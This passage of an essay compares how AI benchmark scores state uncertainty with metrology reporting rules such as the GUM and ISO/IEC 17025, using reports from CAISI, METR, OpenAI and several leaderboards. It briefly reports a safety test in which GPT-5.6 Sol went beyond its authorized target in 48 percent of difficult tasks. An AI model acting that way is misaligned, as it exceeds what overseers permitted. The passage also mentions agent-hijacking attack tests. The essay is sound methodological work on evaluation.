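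Isaac agrees with JCGM, and the speed of light offers one argument for that view. Physicists could see that Birge's value was wrong because its stated uncertainty was small enough for later results to conflict with it. If the uncertainty had been ± 20 km/s, the new measurements would have seemed consistent with the old ones, and nobody would have had a reason to look for the error. But ± 20 km/s would have been more useful to someone who needed the speed of light in 1942, and a safety factor based on a long record of errors is not arbitrary. As with the SWE-bench Verified budget, publishing both figures would help both the readers who check for errors and those who need to use the value.

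### What carries over to AI scores

The causes apply to AI evaluation with little change. The token cap that left 90 GPQA Diamond answers unreadable was an unlisted component of uncertainty until someone checked the responses. Evaluators may also stop looking for errors too soon. Anthropic found its container errors on Terminal-Bench after its scores did not match the official leaderboard. An error that moved the scores towards the leaderboard might have gone unnoticed.

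Evaluators can use the top-down method too, and the SWE-bench Verified results for two Claude models give a small example. CAISI's and Anthropic's scores differ by 1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.3 points for Mythos Preview. The variance implied by a pair of results is half the squared difference, so averaging the two pairs gives a standard deviation between evaluators of √((1.5² + 4.3²)/4), or 2.3 points. Two pairs are far too few for a reliable figure. The evaluators also used different harnesses and token budgets, so part of the spread reflects different measurands rather than error. Both used the same benchmark, so the comparison can't be used to estimate errors from faulty tests or memorized solutions. A better study would give several teams the same written definition of the measurand, have each build its own harness, and have some write their own questions.

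The factor of two from physics and medicine is harder to apply to AI scores, because the scores have upper and lower limits and because evaluators share questions and software far more than laboratories share equipment. Until somebody compiles repeated AI evaluations, as Bailey did for other fields, an evaluator could include such a factor only as a rough Type B judgement.

Checking past uncertainties in this way may be difficult for AI scores, because AI systems change and physical constants do not. The error in the 1935 value for the speed of light took about 14 years to expose, but the later experiments were still measuring the same quantity. A company may withdraw a model within months or alter the software around it, and benchmark developers replace faulty or easy tasks. A different score on a later version is therefore weak evidence of whether the original uncertainty was large enough.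 However, repeating an AI test usually takes days instead of a decade, so evaluators can arrange independent repeats while the model is still available. They can also save its outputs for others to grade again later. If a model's weights are public, anyone who keeps a copy of the weights, the questions and the harness can repeat the test years afterwards.

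## How AI reports state uncertainty, compared with the GUM's rules

A customer who receives a gauge block certificate did not see the measurement and has to rely on the certificate. The GUM therefore has rules for reporting a result as well as for calculating its uncertainty. AI developers and leaderboards do not have to follow these rules, but comparing their reports with the rules shows what information readers of AI scores usually lack.

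### Reporting rules in the GUM

JCGM wants the information needed to re-evaluate a measurement to be available to anyone who needs it. A short certificate may refer readers to published documents for the details, if the laboratory keeps those documents consistent with the procedure it uses. A laboratory in doubt should provide too much information rather than too little, and should ask whether someone could update the result later if new data became available.

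A report that gives an expanded uncertainty should contain:

- a full definition of the measurand
- the result and its expanded uncertainty, with units
- the coverage factor
- the approximate level of confidence, and how the laboratory determined it
- every input's value, standard uncertainty and degrees of freedom, and how the laboratory obtained them
- any correlations between inputs
- the measurement equation, with any sensitivity coefficients found by experiment
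- all corrections and constants, with their sources

If the equation exists only as a computer program, the laboratory can cite the program. METR could meet that requirement for its time horizons by publishing its fitting software.

JCGM advises against writing a standard uncertainty after "±" because readers traditionally take that symbol to mark an interval with a high level of confidence. A laboratory can put the standard uncertainty in parentheses instead. In JCGM's example, a mass standard of 100.02147 g with a combined standard uncertainty of 0.35 mg is written as 100.02147(35) g, where the digits in parentheses are the standard uncertainty in the last two places. The "±" symbol suits the expanded uncertainty, which for this mass is 0.79 mg, with a coverage factor of 2.26 based on nine degrees of freedom. Two significant digits are usually enough for either kind of uncertainty.

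When one measurement determines several quantities, JCGM also asks for the correlations between the results. This applies whenever AI evaluators give several models the same questions. Publishing the question-level results would let readers calculate the correlations.

### Rules for accredited testing laboratories

A testing laboratory can apply for accreditation, in which an outside body checks its competence against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. Under this standard, when readers need the uncertainty to interpret the results, a test report must state it if it matters to the validity or use of the results, if the customer asks for it, or if it affects whether the result meets a specified limit. ILAC (2021), the global association for laboratory accreditation, stresses in its guidelines that this is a strict requirement. In one of its examples, routine testing of waste water, the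 customer needs the uncertainty to judge how close the water is to the legal limit before deciding whether to change the treatment plant.

A laboratory that declares a pass or a failure needs a decision rule for taking uncertainty into account, and so does an AI developer that sets a safety threshold. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that scores 50 percent or more on a test of a dangerous skill, and a new model scores 47 percent with an expanded uncertainty of 6 points. The model needs no extra safeguards if the rule uses only the score, but it does need them if the rule requires the whole interval, 41 to 53 percent, to be below the threshold.

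Laboratories can't always evaluate every component of uncertainty. When they can't, ILAC suggests that accreditation bodies encourage a disclaimer, such as a statement that the expanded uncertainty does not include uncertainty from sampling. An expanded uncertainty makes no sense for tests that only identify or classify something, so ILAC suggests giving the probabilities of false positives and false negatives instead. For an AI grader, those are the error rates used earlier to correct a score. ILAC adds that the uncertainty of a numerical result still matters when a laboratory converts the result into a pass or a failure.

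CAISI could report GLM-5.2's GPQA Diamond score in this style without running the model again:

> GLM-5.2's accuracy on questions like those in GPQA Diamond is 91.4 ± 4.0 percent. The number after ± is an expanded uncertainty, equal to the standard uncertainty of 2.0 points multiplied by a coverage factor of 2, which gives about 95 percent coverage. It includes uncertainty from the choice of questions and chance variation in the answers, but not from the wording of the prompt or possible leaks of the questions into training data.

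### Current AI reports

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 already contains much of what JCGM asks for. It describes each benchmark and names the compressed version of the model that CAISI ran. It also gives the full text of the special mathematics prompt and reports how much scores fell without it, which amounts to a sensitivity coefficient found by experiment. The uncertainties are harder to interpret, because error bars are standard errors in the individual benchmark charts but 95 percent intervals in the overall capability charts, and the results table uses "±" without a label.

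The ± figures in different reports can mislead anyone who compares them. Claude Opus 4.8 has a score of 87.1 ± 1.5 on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's table and 78.9 ± 2.6 on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. The larger ± doesn't show that the Terminal-Bench score is less precise, because 2.6 is apparently the half-width of a 95 percent interval, equivalent to a standard uncertainty of only 1.3 points. The Terminal-Bench figure also reflects only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, while CAISI's includes uncertainty from the choice of problems.

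OpenAI has acknowledged a similar limitation in its own intervals. Messing reports that in the GPT-5 system card (August 2025), the company said it resamples the model's attempts at each problem and warned that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". In an extreme example, if a model always solves six of ten problems and always fails the other four, every resample gives 60 percent and the interval has zero width. The exact binomial interval for the model's success rate on problems of the same kind is 26 to 88 percent.

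Announcements of new models tend to be briefer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a 2026 model, opens with scores of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench, with no intervals beside them. It also reports a safety test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 percent. The upper limit on GPT-6 Astra's true rate depends on the number of trials, which the page does not give alongside the result. The exact binomial method puts that limit at 3.6 percent for 100 trials and 0.4 percent for 1,000.

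Small gaps on leaderboards raise the same problem. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports scores of 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 59 for Claude Opus 5.5 on an index that combines many benchmarks, but gives no interval for either. Averaging benchmarks reduces the uncertainty. If the index averaged ten benchmarks equally, and the difference between the two models had a standard uncertainty of 2 points on each, the difference in the index would have a standard uncertainty of 0.6 points. Even then, a gap would have to be about 1.2 points to be significant.

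| Report | Uncertainty given | Sources included | Main sources left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra launch page | None beside the headline scores | None | All |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 system card | Confidence interval | Repeated attempts | Choice of problems, prompt, harness |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 assessment | Standard error | Usually items and runs | Prompt, harness, faulty tests, contamination |
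| METR, time horizons | 95 percent interval | Task families, tasks, runs | Human times, choice of curve, harness |
| Terminal-Bench leaderboard | Apparently a 95 percent interval | Repeated runs | Choice of tasks, harness |
| Chatbot Arena leaderboard | Confidence interval | Sample of matches | Selection among private versions |
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | None beside the scores | None | All |

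METR's interval includes the most sources of uncertainty, and METR has also published tests of several effects that the interval leaves out. No report in the table combines all the components into one budget.

Messing's survey of ten benchmarks found the same gap. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena report intervals that account for the choice of items. MLE-bench and PaperBench, two tests of AI research skills, report the standard error across repeated runs, and SWE-bench reports no interval. None of the ten separates the variance due to prompts, temperature or interactions. Messing's own analysis of AILuminate is close to a published uncertainty budget, but it has no Type B entries, and it appears in a research paper rather than in the benchmark's reported results.

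### Surveys of published results

Anand audited research papers that use AI graders to compare systems. Anand sampled 320 of the 628 papers found by fixed searches, and 227 of the sampled papers made such a comparison.

| What the paper states | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Which model graded the answers | 91% |
| Number of items | 70% |
| Any kind of uncertainty | 46% |
| Exact version of the grader | 39% |
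| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 20% |
| Control for the order of the answers | 16% |

An AI model coded the papers, and Anand had a person independently code 30 of them as a check. The two agreed closely on whether a paper reports repeating the evaluation, with the person counting 17 percent and the model 20 percent. They agreed less on whether a paper reports uncertainty, for which Anand's summary gives a range of 46 to 67 percent.

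The improvements claimed in these papers are often small. Anand found 17 claimed improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points when converted to a 0-to-5 scale. None reached 0.54 points, the smallest significant difference in Anand's study with MT-Bench's 80 questions and one grader. Some of the improvements may still be real, because a test this imprecise would miss most true differences that small. The 0.54-point threshold also depends on Anand's general-purpose rubric and nine-grader panel, but using MT-Bench's own instructions lowered it by less than a tenth.

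In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each record included basic settings such as the temperature and the prompt template. At least one setting was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a score, the outside reports contained 16.6 percent of the fields and the developers' reports contained none. Some of the missing settings may be in the original documents but not in the database.

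For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in 51.9 percent of cases. This resembles the dark uncertainty that metrologists find when they compare laboratories. Without the settings, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement is error and how much comes from running different tests under the same name.

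### Selective reporting

An uncertainty budget describes how far one result might be from the true value. It assumes that the evaluator would have reported the result whatever it turned out to be. If a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, the budget may be correct for each version and still wrong for the published score.

Suppose a developer tests $K$ equally good versions, each with independent normal errors and a correctly stated standard uncertainty. The 95 percent interval around the best score contains the true value only if none of the versions was lucky enough to score more than 1.96 standard uncertainties too high. (The chance that all of them scored far too low is negligible for more than a few versions.) The coverage is therefore about

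$$0.975^K$$

which is 88 percent for five versions, 78 percent for ten and 50 percent for the 27 private versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena.

Messing estimated that choosing the best of 27 gains 56 Elo points with one AI grader and one prompt wording. That estimate came from a sample with a median of 163 matches per model, while models on the live leaderboard have a median of 3,464 votes at launch. With that many votes, Messing projects that the gain would fall to 10 points with human voters but only to 41 with the single AI grader, because more votes don't reduce the grader's own error. A 41-point lead means winning about 56 percent of matches. Averaging over three graders and five wordings would reduce the projected gain to 7 points.

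A reader would need to know that there were 27 versions to try to correct for the selection. The correction would be about two standard uncertainties if the versions were equally good, and smaller if the winner was better. As with the choice of a prompt, choosing the version on one set of data and scoring it on another would avoid the problem. CAISI used this approach when it tested how easily attackers could hijack AI agents. For each model, it used a development set to pick the most effective of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack's success rate on separate test cases.

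### Current guidance for AI evaluators

In January 2026 NIST released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, one of its three main parts deals with analysing and reporting results. Comments closed on March 31, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. (NIST AI 800-3, the report on statistical models discussed with GPQA Diamond, is a separate document.)

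Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft, argues that evaluators should make a system's reliability an objective in its own right, alongside accuracy. If reliability includes giving the same answer each time, variation between runs becomes part of the measurand. An evaluator would then report this variation as a result and also include it in the uncertainty of the average score.

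The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The document advises outside evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. It does not specify which sources of uncertainty these should cover, so an evaluator could follow the advice by reporting an interval that covers only the variation between repeated runs.

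Its advice on records is much closer to the GUM's. Evaluators should keep full logs and note the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and every setting. They should also record which settings they tried and discarded, which would give readers some of the information they need to correct for selection.

To prevent selection bias, the International Network suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the items to tune prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave 40 to 59 questions for the final score, and the standard uncertainty of a score like GLM-5.2's would rise from 2.0 points to between 3.7 and 4.4. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of tuning items matters more than their share. For a small benchmark, it may be better to tune on similar questions from elsewhere and keep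 all its items for the final score.

Another recommendation is that evaluators check early results against the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to detect a faulty setup, but it could introduce bias because it encourages the habit Birge described among physicists of looking for faults only until a result agrees with the accepted one. Reading a random sample of logs even when the scores agree would reduce the bias.

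Reuel and colleagues want to make existing information easier to find. Their Evaluation Cards combine details of a benchmark, a test run and a model in one record, and flag missing settings, incomplete documentation, scores that come only from the developer, and differences between reports. Evaluators don't have to fill in every field, because earlier schemes with long forms attracted few users. None of the four flags shows how large a score's uncertainty is, but the records would help others estimate it.

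### Objections to requiring a full budget

The main objection is cost. Estimating every component by experiment means running the model with several prompts and harnesses and using several graders, and outside evaluators often have small budgets. The International Network leaves open what they should give up first. A laboratory following the GUM can take a component from earlier studies instead of measuring it, or use ILAC's disclaimer to say that it left the component out. Both options cost almost nothing, though a figure from earlier studies may fit the new model badly.

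The GUM accepts that people report many everyday measurements, such as the weight on a shop scale, without an uncertainty. It accepts this because many of the instruments undergo regular calibration or legal inspection, so anyone who needs the uncertainty can infer it from the specifications. Benchmarks seldom have an equivalent specification, but their maintainers could publish one with each version, giving typical uncertainty components for the choice of items, the wording of the prompt, the harness and the grader. Evaluators could then cite it as they would a manufacturer's data sheet.

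This would also make budgets faster to prepare. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra within about three months, and a budget that takes months to prepare would describe a model that people had stopped using. Maintainers can estimate many of the components before a new model exists, but not contamination or a grader's bias toward a particular model, which they would need to check at each release.

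A full uncertainty budget for each score could mislead readers who only want to know which model is best, because intervals that include errors shared by all the models would make the models look harder to tell apart than they are. These readers need the uncertainty of the difference between each pair of scores, or a ranking that groups models the test can't separate. A developer who reports ± 9 while competitors report ± 2 on the same test would also look worse for being more thorough, so voluntary reporting may not spread far unless leaderboards apply the same rule to everyone.

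Publishing a score with no uncertainty, or an interval with no explanation of what it includes, is harder to justify. ILAC recommends that laboratories report uncertainty routinely, partly because they often cannot know how a customer will use a result. Some people who use benchmark scores also need more than a ranking. Messing notes that scores on SWE-bench, LegalBench and HealthBench are used in estimates of how much human work AI could replace.
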